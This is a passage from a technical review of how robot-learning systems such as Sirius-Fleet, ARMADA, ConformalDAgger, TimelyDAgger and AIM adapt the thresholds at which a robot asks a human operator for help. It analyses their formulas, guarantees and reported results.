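Only the novelty test has a threshold that depends on the intervention ratio. The failure test adapts through its labels. If people stop taking over in some situation, the next classifier has no recent examples that mark that situation as dangerous. The earlier monitor instead trained its classifier on all rounds together. Old takeovers record mistakes that the current policy may no longer make, so training on them could cause false alarms. But the latest round has the fewest takeovers and may not include a rare mistake. Fine-tuning the existing classifier instead of training a new one is a compromise, since the classifier should keep some of what it learned earlier.

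Each task gets its own threshold because the same robot can be good at closing doors and bad at placing mugs. A shared threshold would trigger too many requests on the first task or too few on the second. *Reward-DAgger* instead tests whether a single trigger setting, based on a general measure of task progress, works on new tasks without recalibration. If it does, builders would need to collect much less data, since Sirius-Fleet's ten real tasks required 1,000 supervised attempts in the first round alone.

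### The percentile formula

Liu and colleagues choose the percentile with a formula whose three constants they fitted to a set of calibration runs:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · exp(−3.2 · p)

If θ is 91.6 and the validation set has 1,000 states, the distances of about 916 states are below the threshold and about 84 are above it. A higher θ raises the threshold, so the robot asks for help less often.

The stated aim is to loosen the test for tasks the robot does well, but the formula does the opposite if p is the intervention ratio, as the paper's text defines it. A robot that never needed help has p = 0 and θ = 77.5, the strictest setting, while a robot under human control all the time gets 94.5, the loosest.

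The mismatch disappears if p is the autonomous share, one minus the intervention ratio, which is the horizontal axis in the graph of the fitted curve. The percentile then rises from 77.5 to about 94.5 as the robot improves. Liu and colleagues most likely fitted the curve to the autonomous share but wrote the symbol for the intervention ratio in the formula. A different meaning of "percentile" can't explain the mismatch, because a second diagram labels θ% of the data as familiar and the rest as novel.

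| Autonomous share | θ, with p as the autonomous share | Validation states above the threshold | θ, with p as the intervention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.9 | 14.1% | 93.8 |
| 0.5 | 91.6 | 8.4% | 91.6 |
| 0.8 | 93.8 | 6.2% | 85.9 |
| 1 | 94.5 | 5.5% | 77.5 |

Using the formula as written in the text would set the wrong threshold at both high and low levels of autonomy. The fully autonomous robot would exceed its threshold on 22.5% of validation states instead of 5.5%, which wastes the operator's time. The robot that controls only a fifth of its own steps would exceed its threshold on 6.2% instead of 14.1%, which is worse because this robot most needs watching. The two readings of the formula agree when the robot controls half of its steps, so a test at that value alone would miss the error.

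When the formula is read correctly, about half of the total loosening happens before the autonomous share reaches 0.2. The percentile moves by only 0.65 points between 0.8 and 1, so noise in the measured share has little effect once the robot does most of the work on its own. An error of 0.1 in either direction around a share of 0.8 changes θ by less than a point overall, compared with about six points around 0.2.

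The flat end also means that the requests never stop. Even at full autonomy, 5.5% of validation states stay above the threshold, much as ThriftyDAgger's budget keeps producing requests from a robot that never fails. That is about ten steps in a run of 186. The robot asks for help in every run if those steps form one stretch in each run, but only rarely if they are concentrated in a few odd runs. The actual rate will differ from 5.5% because the live test averages distances over several predicted futures and the robot may visit states outside the validation set. The cost rule in the previous section has no such floor, since its cut-off keeps rising as failures become rarer. A floor is defensible for a novelty test, because a robot with a perfect record on familiar objects has not shown that it can handle unfamiliar ones. But the builder should choose the floor deliberately, and the formula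 does not include the cost of a request or of a missed failure.

The larger problem is that the intervention ratio counts steps rather than tasks. A robot that needed one 15-step takeover in every 186-step run would never finish a task alone, yet its autonomous share would be 0.92 and its percentile 94.3, almost the loosest possible. A builder could instead use the share of runs completed without a takeover, which is zero for this robot, and refit the constants.

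The threshold also depends on the operator. The most active student in the Sirius study would produce a threshold that 9.3% of validation states exceed, while the least active would produce one that 6.1% exceed. Once the robot decides when people look, a looser threshold can lower the ratio by itself.

### Results over three rounds

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 tasks on a real arm, with five human operators. They trained the first policy on 50 demonstrations per task. People supervised the entire first round, then watched only on request.

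| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, autonomous success | 27.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| Simulation, combined success | fully supervised | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Real robot, autonomous success | 25.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Real robot, combined success | fully supervised | 92.5% | 96.3% |

The reported gains in autonomous success, 13% and 45%, are in percentage points, and the combined success rate ended above 95% in both settings. The score for success per unit of human effort also rose. Working backwards from that score gives human involvement in roughly 38% of steps in simulation and 24% on the real robot by the third round.

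The simulated policy still failed in three out of five runs without help, so most of its 95.8% success rate came from human help. The robot in the thousand-episode example failed far less often, in 5% of its runs.

There is no sign that the system missed a larger share of failures after the threshold was loosened, which is mildly reassuring. The table allows a rough estimate, assuming that help never spoils a run that would have succeeded. In round 2 on the real robot, the monitor and the operators together rescued 84% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and in round 3 they rescued 87%. In simulation, the figures were 92% and 93%.

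This can't be credited to the adaptive threshold, because the policy, the classifier, the clusters and the percentile all changed between rounds. A better classifier could have made up for a threshold that was too loose. The ablation experiments, which remove one part of a system at a time, cover the multi-task world model, the two warning tests and the multi-task policy, but none compares an adaptive percentile with a fixed one while holding everything else constant. Sirius-Fleet beat ThriftyDAgger and two systems with fixed thresholds on five simulated tasks, and Liu and colleagues blame fixed thresholds for the excessive takeovers or lower success of those systems. But the competing systems also used different warning scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the score.

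An engineer could run the missing experiment with little effort by testing the policy and detector from round 3 once with the percentile from round 2 and once with the new one, then counting requests and missed failures in each case. The effect may well be small. For a task whose autonomous share rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the formula would lower the flagged share of validation states only from 8.4% to 6.2%.

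### Changing one part at a time

Later work has produced larger drops in human effort, but it is just as hard to tell what caused them. In the experiments for *ARMADA* (2025), the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. ARMADA's procedure for rewinding the robot required more human help at first, so its intervention rate started higher and had more room to fall.

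*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tests a change to the threshold alone, in a system where the helper is a specialist policy instead of a person. After six rounds of training, the researchers left the specialist unchanged and used separate validation runs to choose a new threshold, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5. The reported failure figure fell by about 40%, from 2.43 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. At a threshold of zero the specialist always acts, so lowering the threshold made the robot ask for help more often.

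The tighter threshold makes sense under the cost rule because help from a well-trained specialist prevents more failures, so it is worth requesting at a lower level of risk. The extra requests also take up nobody's time, whereas with a human helper they would have added to the workload. A builder who assumes that every recalibration should loosen the threshold would have missed this improvement. A threshold chosen on fresh validation runs can move either way, while a formula tied to the intervention ratio tightens it only if people start stepping in more.

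Sirius-Fleet's update also lags by one round. The intervention ratio is measured on the policy that has just finished its round, but the new threshold applies to the policy that replaces it. This makes the threshold more cautious than necessary while the robot improves. If retraining makes the robot worse at some task, though, the new policy starts with a threshold based on its predecessor's better performance.

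A check before deployment reduces that risk. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the system trains a fresh update to the original policy in each round and accepts it only if it passes a test on held-out data. Otherwise the robot keeps its current policy. An engineer could apply the same rule to the policy, detector and threshold together, since a threshold that was safe with the old policy may not be safe with the new one.

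Replacing the policy can stop the detector from working, and then no threshold helps. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, with unannounced switches to a new task and new policy weights. A detector fitted before the switch had a ROC-AUC of 62% on its original task and 54% afterwards, close to guessing. Retraining it on the new outcomes, as Sirius-Fleet does between rounds, raised the figure to about 63%. A detector that learned after every run reached 66%, so periodic retraining achieved roughly three quarters of that gain.

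## Adjusting the threshold after each correction

The system can update a threshold, like a detector, after every run instead of waiting for the end of a deployment round. It moves the threshold slightly whenever a person's response shows that a request was unnecessary or missing. The update is one line of arithmetic, but it is easy to step in the wrong direction, and the result depends heavily on the step size and on which events count as errors.

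### Equal steps up and down

*ARMADA*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses the simplest such rule. Its detector, FLOAT, compares the current run with 50 human demonstrations of the same task. The policy's image encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, and FLOAT compares the embeddings from the run with those from each demonstration by a method called optimal transport. It gives both the same total weight, spread evenly over their time steps, and finds the way to move the weight from one to the other that gives the smallest total. Moving weight between two steps adds more to the total the less alike they look. A robot that does what the demonstrator did, only more slowly, still gets a low total. The warning score is the lowest total across the 50 demonstrations.

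The threshold is the (100 − δ)th percentile of the scores of successful runs. Initially, δ is 10, so about one in ten successful runs scores above the threshold. The system changes δ by 2.5 points after each mistake.

According to the paper's text, δ goes down after a missed failure and up after a false alarm, but it should do the reverse. Lowering δ raises the percentile, so the robot would ask for help less often after failing without a warning. Four missed failures in a row would take δ to zero and put the threshold at the highest score of any successful run. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the system, because two other formulas in the paper are also inverted. One uses the similarity of two embeddings as the cost of matching them, instead of their difference, and the other weights the detection rate by the share of successes instead of failures. A builder can catch this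 kind of mistake by running the update on a single missed failure and checking that the robot asks for help more readily afterwards.

Even in the right direction, equal steps have a consequence that is easy to overlook. The threshold settles where missed failures are as common as false alarms. At that point the number of requests equals the number of runs that would fail without help, since every missed failure is offset by one false alarm. Requests therefore fall automatically as the robot improves, which sounds ideal. But with the bell curves and costs assumed earlier for the thousand episodes (1 unit per request, 20 per missed failure), the result is poor:

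| Failures without help | Threshold | Requests | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | equal steps | 200 | about 38 | about 950 |
| 200 | lowest cost | 394 | about 6 | 512 |
| 50 | equal steps | 50 | about 16 | about 377 |
| 50 | lowest cost | 140 | 5 | 240 |

As the robot improves, the share of failures that it misses rises from 19% to 33%. Larger steps after missed failures than after false alarms would correct this, but no single ratio between them suits both rounds. For the threshold to settle where cost is lowest, the step after a missed failure would have to be about 34 times the step after a false alarm in the first round and 19 times in the second.

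ARMADA's published results give little evidence of how well the rule works. FLOAT's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four real tasks, with 30 trials per task in each rollout stage, which was more than 20 points above the best competing detector. But the developers report no comparison between the moving threshold and a fixed one, so this figure can't show how much the rule contributed. ARMADA's intervention rate fell more than twice as far as that of Sirius, but this comparison doesn't isolate the rule either, because the two systems learned from different kinds of corrections. After an alarm, ARMADA rewinds the robot to the last moment when its score was at most a fifth of the current one, and a person puts the scene back as it was then. For example, the person stands a fallen mug upright before the correction starts. The developers credit this rewinding for a rise in success rate more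 than four times as large as that of Sirius.

The live rule also depends on someone noticing missed failures. ARMADA records a run as a success if it reaches its time limit without an alarm. An unnoticed failure would therefore not tighten the threshold, and it would add a high score to the successful runs used to set it.

### Quantile tracking

A better-founded rule starts from a target. Suppose an engineer wants a level q that only a share α of incoming scores exceed. Let err be 1 if the latest score was above q and 0 otherwise. After each score, quantile tracking sets

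q(t+1) = q(t) + γ · (err − α),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1, an error raises q by 0.9γ and a correct step lowers it by 0.1γ. One error therefore moves q as far as nine correct steps move it back, and q stays level on average only when one score in ten exceeds it.

The formula comes from a loss function that adds 1 − α for each unit by which a score lies above q, and α for each unit by which it lies below. The average loss is lowest when a fraction α of scores exceed q. The derivative of the loss with respect to q is −(1 − α) if the score is above q and α if it is below, which equals α − err in both cases. A gradient descent step of size γ therefore adds γ · (err − α) to q.

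The rule has a guarantee with an unusually short proof. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

q(T+1) − q(1) = γ · (number of errors − αT),

and dividing by γT turns this into

error rate − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (γT).

If the scores lie between 0 and B, q stays close to that range. When q is above B, no score can exceed it, so it can only fall. When q is below 0, every score exceeds it, so it can only rise. If q starts between 0 and B, its net change is at most B + γ, so the error rate differs from α by at most (B + γ) / (γT).

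The guarantee holds even if runs differ from one another and conditions change, whereas split conformal prediction needs new runs to resemble the calibration set. However, it covers only the long-run average. For scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.05, the gap between the average error rate and the target is at most 21/T after T labelled steps. That is 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 21 points after 100, which is hardly useful for a target of 10%. A larger γ tightens the bound in fewer steps but makes the threshold fluctuate more. With γ = 0.05 and a 10% target, raising q from 0.5 to 0.7 takes five errors, and bringing it back takes 40 correct steps.

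An older relative moves a percentile instead of the threshold itself. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working error level α(t), lower it after an error and raise it after a correct step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err).

The threshold is then the (1 − α(t)) quantile of recent scores. ARMADA's δ, with its direction corrected, has a similar role when the error is a false alarm. A builder doesn't need to know the scale of the scores, which helps when retraining the detector changes that scale. But α(t) can fall below zero, where the threshold becomes infinite. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, three errors in a row take α(t) from 0.1 to −0.035, and seven correct steps are then needed to return it to zero. If the errors are false alarms, the robot cannot ask for help during that time. Quantile tracking avoids this because q stays finite.

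### When people label only some steps

Both rules need to find out after every step whether they made an error. On a working robot, a person usually has to act before anyone knows the right action, and people act only some of the time. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt quantile tracking to this case. Let obs be 1 if a label arrives and 0 if not, and let p be the probability that one arrives. The update becomes

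q(t+1) = q(t) + (γ / p) · (err − α) · obs.

If labels arrive at a tenth of the time steps, each update is ten times as large, so the threshold moves as much on average as it would with full labels. But larger updates can make the prediction intervals very wide, as happened with the largest step size tested in forecasts of Amazon's share price with labels 10% of the time. Smaller step sizes kept the intervals narrow and the error rate near its target.

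The paper states a guarantee like the one above, for any sequence of data and any T. However, its proof takes an average over which labels happen to arrive, then drops the average in the last step. That step fails in a small example where every score is 1, q starts at 0, α = 0.1, p = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. The chance that no label arrives in 50 steps is about 0.5%. If that happens, q never moves and every step is an error, so the error rate is 90 points above the target, while the stated bound allows 24.

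The bound does hold on average over the randomness in the labels. For a constant γ and p, the error rate of a single deployment also approaches the target in the long run, but more slowly than the paper's formula suggests. With α = p = 0.1, the typical gap is about 0.9/√T, or 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 3 after 1,000. Most deployments of a single task will be too short to make this gap reassuringly small, and the paper notes that real deployments have a limited length while the guarantee concerns the long run.

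The assumption about people matters more. The proof requires that, for a given input, a label is equally likely whether or not the robot is wrong. But people take over because they think the robot is wrong. Suppose they label half of the errors and 5% of the correct steps, and the engineer uses the overall labeling rate for p. The updates then balance when the true error rate is about 1.1% instead of 10%. If people instead label errors half as often as correct steps, perhaps because the errors look harmless, the true rate settles at about 18%. The engineer can't detect either problem from the formula, because the error rate among the labeled steps is exactly 10% in both cases.

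Zhao, Simmons and colleagues avoid the problem by making part of the feedback random. In simulation, the expert has a 20% chance of providing a label at each step. On the real robot, the interface prompts the person at random at the same rate. Random prompts take up some of the person's attention, but they make p a known number instead of a guess about human behaviour.

### When the expert changes goals

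ConformalDAgger surrounds the robot's proposed action with an interval that should contain the expert's action. The interval widens whenever the expert's action falls outside it and narrows slightly whenever the action falls inside. The robot asks for help when the interval's overall size passes a fixed threshold, 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the real arm. Human corrections rescale the interval's size rather than moving the threshold, which has the same effect.

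An error in this system makes the robot ask more. If the error is a false alarm and q is the request threshold, the identical formula makes the robot ask less. A builder who copies the update from one system to another has to check what the other system counts as an error. (The paper's definition for robot actions also has its inequality reversed, so that an expert action inside the interval would count as a miss. The general definition a few pages earlier is correct.)

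In the simulated test, a robot carried a cup to a goal that the expert preferred. It learned from 10 demonstrations and then went through 15 deployment episodes, with retraining after each. In the fifth episode, the expert switched to a different goal, and expert involvement rose at once from about 20% of steps to about 60%. The 20% was the rate of random feedback, so the robot itself was hardly asking for help before the change. To reach 60%, it must have asked at about half of all steps.

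EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement among copies of the policy, stayed near 30%. The policy's only inputs were the robot's recent positions and whether its gripper was closed. Neither changed when the expert's preference did, so the copies could keep agreeing about the old goal. Only a label from the expert could show that the goal had moved. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action 40% of the time at the switch and about 20% later on, compared with 100% and 40% for EnsembleDAgger. Even 20% is twice the 10% target used in the paper's other experiments. This is expected, because the guarantee applies over the long run and the episodes lasted at most a few hundred steps.

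The extra requests helped the robot learn the new goal faster. A method that only loosens its threshold as the robot gains experience would have requested less help, since the robot had been performing well until the task changed. When the goal moved in three smaller stages, ConformalDAgger increased its requests each time. When the expert never changed, ConformalDAgger requested help about as rarely as the alternatives, and when only the robot's starting position changed, it did about as well as EnsembleDAgger. LazyDAgger, which keeps the expert in control until the policy's action is very close to the expert's, also adapted to the new goal but used more of the expert's time.

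In a test on a real arm, a policy learned to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard from 50 straight-line demonstrations, and the teleoperator then switched to a zigzag. After the switch, the robot's requests accounted for up to about 35 time steps of human control. When the teleoperator kept to straight lines, interval size never reached the limit in the episode examined. After retraining, the robot made a clearer zigzag than policies trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger, though the comparison was by eye.

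Although the intervals adapt automatically, the limit on how much uncertainty triggers a request is fixed and still needs hand-tuning. At 0.03, the simulated robot asked for help at 70–80% of steps in the first episode, before anything had changed. At 0.18 or more, it might never register high uncertainty, and only the random feedback kept the intervals up to date. The experiments used 0.06 because it produced some requests, but not too many, in the early episodes.

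### Moving the threshold only after successes

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* applies quantile tracking directly to the request threshold and uses the outcome of each run as its label. After a successful run, the monitor raises the threshold by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and lowers it by 0.005 if there wasn't. After a failed run, it doesn't change the threshold. The bound for γ = 0.05 applies, with T counting only the successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor catches.

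Updating the threshold after failures as well as successes changes the target, because the rule then holds all alarms, true or false, to 10% of all runs. On the suite used to design the method, about 38% of runs failed, averaged over seven conditions. Alarms on 10% of runs can cover only about a quarter of those failures, even if none of the alarms is false. The experiment gave a similar result. With updates after every run, the monitor flagged 29% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 0.5% of successful ones. With updates only after successes, it flagged 94% and raised false alarms on 8.2%.

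For a reliable robot, the all-runs rule instead produces too many alarms. If only 5% of runs fail, it still raises alarms on 10% of all runs, so at least half of the alarms are false. The false-alarm limit in effect becomes a budget for all alarms, like ThriftyDAgger's. The success-only rule has a milder version of the same problem, since it keeps false alarms at 10% of successes however reliable the robot becomes.

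The 94% also includes alarms at the end of a failing run, when it may be too late to help. On the ten long tasks of the main test suite, 48% of failing runs triggered an alarm before the time the fastest successful run took to finish, compared with 39% for a monitor that never learned. Even these earlier alarms can come after a failure has become irreversible.

The threshold updates only after successful runs, which also explains why the false-alarm rate rose to 19–37% when two changes happened at once. In the hardest of those conditions, 78% of runs failed, so a block of 60 runs contained only about 13 successes and the threshold had few chances to move. The threshold therefore updates least often after a robot suddenly gets much worse, when the old threshold fits badly. By comparison, the false-alarm rate under a single change was 10–12% in the first 20 runs and 9–10% afterwards.

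The monitor also updates its warning score, because changing the threshold cannot fix a score that ranks failures badly. A small network trained before deployment turns the policy's internal features into 130 numbers, and a final layer combines them into the score. After each run, the monitor keeps the network fixed and refits only the final layer by least squares to the outcomes so far. Older runs count slightly less, and a run's length does not affect its total weight. An extra term pulls the layer towards its original values so that a few outcomes cannot distort it. The monitor stores running totals instead of runs, occupies 1 MB, and takes about 2 milliseconds per policy call on a small onboard computer.

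Learning this way takes time. In the replayed runs of four VLAs on real arms, the learning monitor and the frozen one both had a ROC-AUC of 53% in the first ten runs after a switch. In runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor reached 71%, against 51% for the frozen one. The robot is therefore effectively without a working detector for about the first ten runs after a change, and a cautious operator would watch it directly. Learning also made detection worse when nothing changed. On the task they started with, the learning monitor averaged 56% and the frozen one 62%, while *SAFE*'s probe reached 68%.

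Restarting from scratch did worse than continuing to learn. A monitor that was reset at the exact moment of the switch and then refitted to the new task's runs scored 61%, about four points below the one that kept learning. In simulation, a detector that reset automatically ranked failures worse on every suite than one that was never updated.

The evidence for the threshold rule itself comes only from simulation. The real streams contained five calibration runs, too few for a 10% limit, so the paper sets the alarm there to a 50% target and reports no false-alarm rate. The evaluation also used replayed recordings in which nobody stepped in. On a live robot, a run in which somebody took over would give the rule no usable label.

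### When the score changes, the threshold has to follow

Changing the score and the threshold together creates a problem that *AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) calls coverage shock. A threshold that was right for the old score can be badly wrong for the new one, and a slow update takes many steps to correct it.

AdaptNC predicts where a robot or its neighbours will be and draws a region that should contain the true position 90% of the time, but it doesn't decide when to call a person. Ordinary adaptive methods can only make the region larger or smaller. If wind pushes a drone to one side, they have to expand the region in every direction, even though the errors all lie in one. AdaptNC periodically fits a new shape around the densest group of recent errors, giving old errors less weight when conditions seem to be changing quickly. It estimates how quickly they are changing by running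 several copies of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and checking which have recently done best.

After each change of shape, AdaptNC rescores a window of recent observations with the new shape and reruns the threshold updates on them in order. It then continues with the resulting threshold. Tumu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems, each with 50 random seeds and 6,000 steps. Each cell in the table below gives the share of true positions inside the region, with the region's average size in brackets.

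| Problem | Threshold adapts | Both adapt, no replay | Both adapt, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor positioning | 92.2% (43.1) | 94.8% (38.6) | 90.6% (27.8) |
| Robots sharing a space | 80.0% (52.7) | 87.9% (73.5) | 91.6% (43.6) |
| Drone with failing motors | 87.4% (0.44) | 80.1% (0.07) | 92.5% (0.04) |

On the drone problem, changing the score without replay gave worse coverage than leaving the score alone. With replay, coverage was above target and the regions were about a tenth of the size. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. It applies only in the long run and requires, among other things, that the disturbance from changing the score become negligible on average. This may not hold for a robot that gets a new policy every few weeks.

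A builder can use the same procedure for a request threshold. Before a retrained detector goes live, it can score the most recent labelled runs, and the threshold rule can process those scores as if they were new. This takes little computation. In AdaptNC, a change of score with replay took about 100 milliseconds, compared with less than 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary threshold update. But replay works only if the labelled runs still reflect how the robot behaves. If the robot has a new policy, it would have acted differently in those runs, and replaying them through the new detector doesn't correct for that.

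### Using the takeover itself as the label

The methods so far depend on knowing whether the robot was wrong or how its run ended. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what the expert does in the first moments after taking control.

Their warning score uses the features that a VLA passes from its vision-language part to the part that generates actions. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which these features vary most during demonstrations, and the score measures how much of the current feature lies outside those directions. The first threshold comes from the highest scores of successful runs, much as in split conformal prediction. When the score exceeds this threshold, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

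The system then compares the expert's first few actions with the robot's behaviour:

- If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and y = +1.
- If the expert undoes nothing and the policy would have chosen nearly the same actions, the request came too early, and y = −1.
- Otherwise y = 0.

The new threshold is the old one multiplied by exp(−βy). With β = 0.1, a late request lowers the threshold by about 9.5% and an early one raises it by about 10.5%, so one of each returns it to its original value. Multiplying also keeps the threshold positive and makes the step size independent of the score's scale. As with ARMADA's equal steps, the threshold settles where late and early requests are equally common, regardless of how serious each mistake is.

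This label is available after every takeover and requires no extra work from the expert, but it is indirect. An expert who habitually backs the arm away first would make every request seem late. Agreement over the first few actions doesn't prove that the robot would have finished the task, because the hard part may come later. A run without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged, so if the threshold rises so high that the robot stops asking, no later event can lower it.

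TimelyDAgger aims to get better training data from the same amount of expert effort. An expert who takes over too early spends time on steps the robot already does well, and one who takes over too late has to repair a mistake first and may never demonstrate the step that went wrong. TimelyDAgger measured the effect of timing in a simulated drawer task by having the expert take over at six fixed times and training on equal numbers of expert actions. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80.

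They also compared an adaptive threshold with a fixed one, keeping everything else the same, which had not been done for Sirius-Fleet. On both simulated tasks they tried, the policy trained with the adaptive threshold succeeded more often. This is the cleanest evidence so far that adapting a threshold helps, but it only covers how well the policy learns. They did not count missed failures or show that the adaptive threshold reduced people's work.

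The full system led to the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations of task and VLA. Some of that lead reflects the experimental set-up. A program played the expert, and the authors assumed that it could finish the task from any point where it took over, so a late request never resulted in a broken object. A program also simulated human-gated control, stepping in only after a failure had begun, whereas real supervisors often act sooner.

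In a test on a real robot that picked up a cable, passed it between its grippers and plugged it into a board, TimelyDAgger again had the highest success rate at both new board positions. The paper reports selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method, so the size of the lead is hard to trust. In the paper's illustration of the update, the robot asks for help only after misaligning the connector, and the expert has to pull it back. The threshold then drops, and in the next run the robot asks before making the mistake. But the new threshold applies to the whole task, so one late request at the socket also makes the robot quicker to ask while it is picking up the cable, which it could already do.

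## Learning when to ask from human takeovers

TimelyDAgger uses a single threshold, but a learned request rule can treat the socket and the cable pick-up differently because each takeover provides training examples for the situation where it happened. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which Cai and colleagues published in 2025, learns such a rule by imitating an expert's decisions to step in.

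### How AIM scores an action

AIM trains a network Q(s, a) to rate action a in situation s. A high value means that an expert would probably take over if the robot did a.

1. An expert watches the first one or two runs and takes over when necessary.
2. For each situation the expert handled, the network learns a target of −1 for the expert's action.
3. In the same situations, the current policy proposes its own action. If the squared difference from the expert's action is more than a limit ε, the proposed action gets a target of +1. A closer action gets no target, but the network will tend to rate it low because it resembles an action labelled −1.
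4. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to situations that no expert has handled. It pulls the value of each action towards 0.99 times the highest value at the next step. A value of 1 ten steps ahead therefore becomes about 0.9 now, which lets the robot ask before it makes the mistake.
5. The system rates the current policy's actions in all the situations the robot has handled alone and sets the threshold β at the 95th percentile. The robot asks for help when its next action scores above β.

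The expert then keeps control until the robot's proposed action is within ε of their own. The published algorithm computes ε once, as the average squared difference between the policy's and the expert's actions after the first runs, but keeps updating the policy, the network and β.

Because step 3 uses the current policy's actions, a robot that keeps making the same mistake keeps getting +1 labels for it, a property that ensemble disagreement lacks.

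Step 4 has a flaw as published. It uses the highest value at the next step, which belongs to the action the expert would object to most, even though the robot may not choose that action. A car that has learned to avoid a roadblock could keep a high score near it because driving into it remains possible. AIM adapts this step from PVP, a human-gated method that gives high values to the expert's actions, so the maximum in PVP corresponds to good behaviour. AIM reverses the labels but keeps the maximum. Using the value of the robot's own next action would fix the flaw.

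### Do requests fall automatically?

Cai and colleagues argue that the robot asks less as its policy approaches the expert's, because fewer actions get +1 labels and the values fall towards −1. This would follow if β were fixed, but β is a percentile of the same values. As with ThriftyDAgger's thresholds, a change that lowers all the values but keeps their ranking doesn't change the requests.

By construction, 5% of the stored situations score above β. The robot can ask less often than that only if the situations it meets now rank lower than the stored ones as a whole. Let w be the share of stored situations that come from recent runs, and let r_new and r_old be the shares of recent and older situations that score above β. Then

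0.05 = w · r_new + (1 − w) · r_old.

If a fifth of the store is recent and 6% of the older situations are above β, only 1% of the recent ones are. The request rate can therefore fall while the store still holds difficult situations that the robot has learned to avoid, such as a car drifting towards the verge. As recent runs make up more of the store, w approaches 1 and the request rate returns to 5%.

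Another effect pushes requests up. The store contains only steps the robot controlled, so it leaves out the situations that triggered requests. Each update then takes the 95th percentile of situations that mostly fell below earlier thresholds, and β creeps downwards. Suppose the robot's situations and their values stopped changing. By the time the store had grown tenfold, the share of situations that trigger a request would have risen from 5% to about 16%. (If the store has grown by a factor n, the share below the threshold is 0.95 · n^(−1/19).)

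Cai, Peng and Zhou's guide to their code, *Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM)* (2025), describes the 5% as an "intended switch-to-human frequency" that users can set according to their budget for expert help. It is much like ThriftyDAgger's budget.

Even so, requests did fall in one test, on a simplified driving course. After 2,000 training steps, the car using AIM asked for help only near some traffic cones and a roadblock. After 3,000 it no longer asked at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it didn't ask at all. With ThriftyDAgger, the car still asked near both obstacles. Recomputing thresholds as percentiles can't explain the difference, because ThriftyDAgger does that too. AIM's score must have ranked the car's current situations below its older ones, as the equation requires. That ranking is easier to achieve on a short course with a few fixed obstacles than in a deployment that keeps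 producing new kinds of difficulty.

A builder who wants the number of requests to fall more reliably could have the robot ask only when the score is above both β and a fixed level, such as 0, which is halfway between the two labels. The percentile would then limit the request rate without keeping it from falling. The builder would still need to check the fixed level after each retraining, because the network's values can shift.

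### AIM's results in simulation

Cai and colleagues trained cars on 50 simulated road maps and tested them on 50 others without the expert's help. Each method could use the expert for up to 2,000 steps.

| Method | Success without help | Steps under expert control | All training steps | Expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 7,700 | 24% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 9,500 | 21% |
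| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 3,600 | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% | 900 | 2,000 | 45% |

AIM's car almost matched the expert, which succeeded 84% of the time. These figures average the best checkpoint from each of five training runs, which probably makes every method look better than it is. HG-DAgger's expert drove for only 900 steps but had to watch all 2,000.

These results show that AIM's car learned more from about the same amount of expert driving. They don't show that it asked for help less, because the expert drove a slightly larger share of the steps than with ThriftyDAgger. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. This presumably refers to the expert steps needed to reach a given success rate, since the totals in the table are nearly equal.

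The expert's share was 24% even though the request rate was set at 5%, because the setting controls how often takeovers start, not how long they last. With requests at 5% of the robot's own steps, takeovers averaging six or seven steps would account for the 24%. Shorter takeovers would reduce the expert's share even if the robot asked just as often.

AIM also asked for help at useful moments. When the expert would brake or turn sharply, AIM's car soon disagreed with the expert less often than cars trained with the other robot-gated methods. A new policy trained only on the demonstrations AIM had requested did about as well as one trained on demonstrations from PVP, in which the expert watches all the time.

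The evidence that AIM reduces the expert's effort is better in a grid world where an agent must go through several doors to reach a goal. AIM reached 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000. The expert took 9% of all steps with AIM and 27% with ThriftyDAgger.

Removing temporal-difference learning cut AIM's driving success rate from 82% to 57%. Using the labels as rewards instead of as targets for Q cut it to 61%. Either change removes nearly all of AIM's lead, so the way it spreads values between situations matters. No experiment replaced the moving percentile with a fixed threshold, so the moving threshold's contribution is unknown.

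The experts in all these tests were trained networks, which don't get tired, hesitate or need time to work out what is happening, so counting their steps does not measure human workload. Twenty takeovers of five steps each also count the same as one takeover of a hundred steps, though most people would find the twenty far more disruptive.

### When people step in at the wrong time

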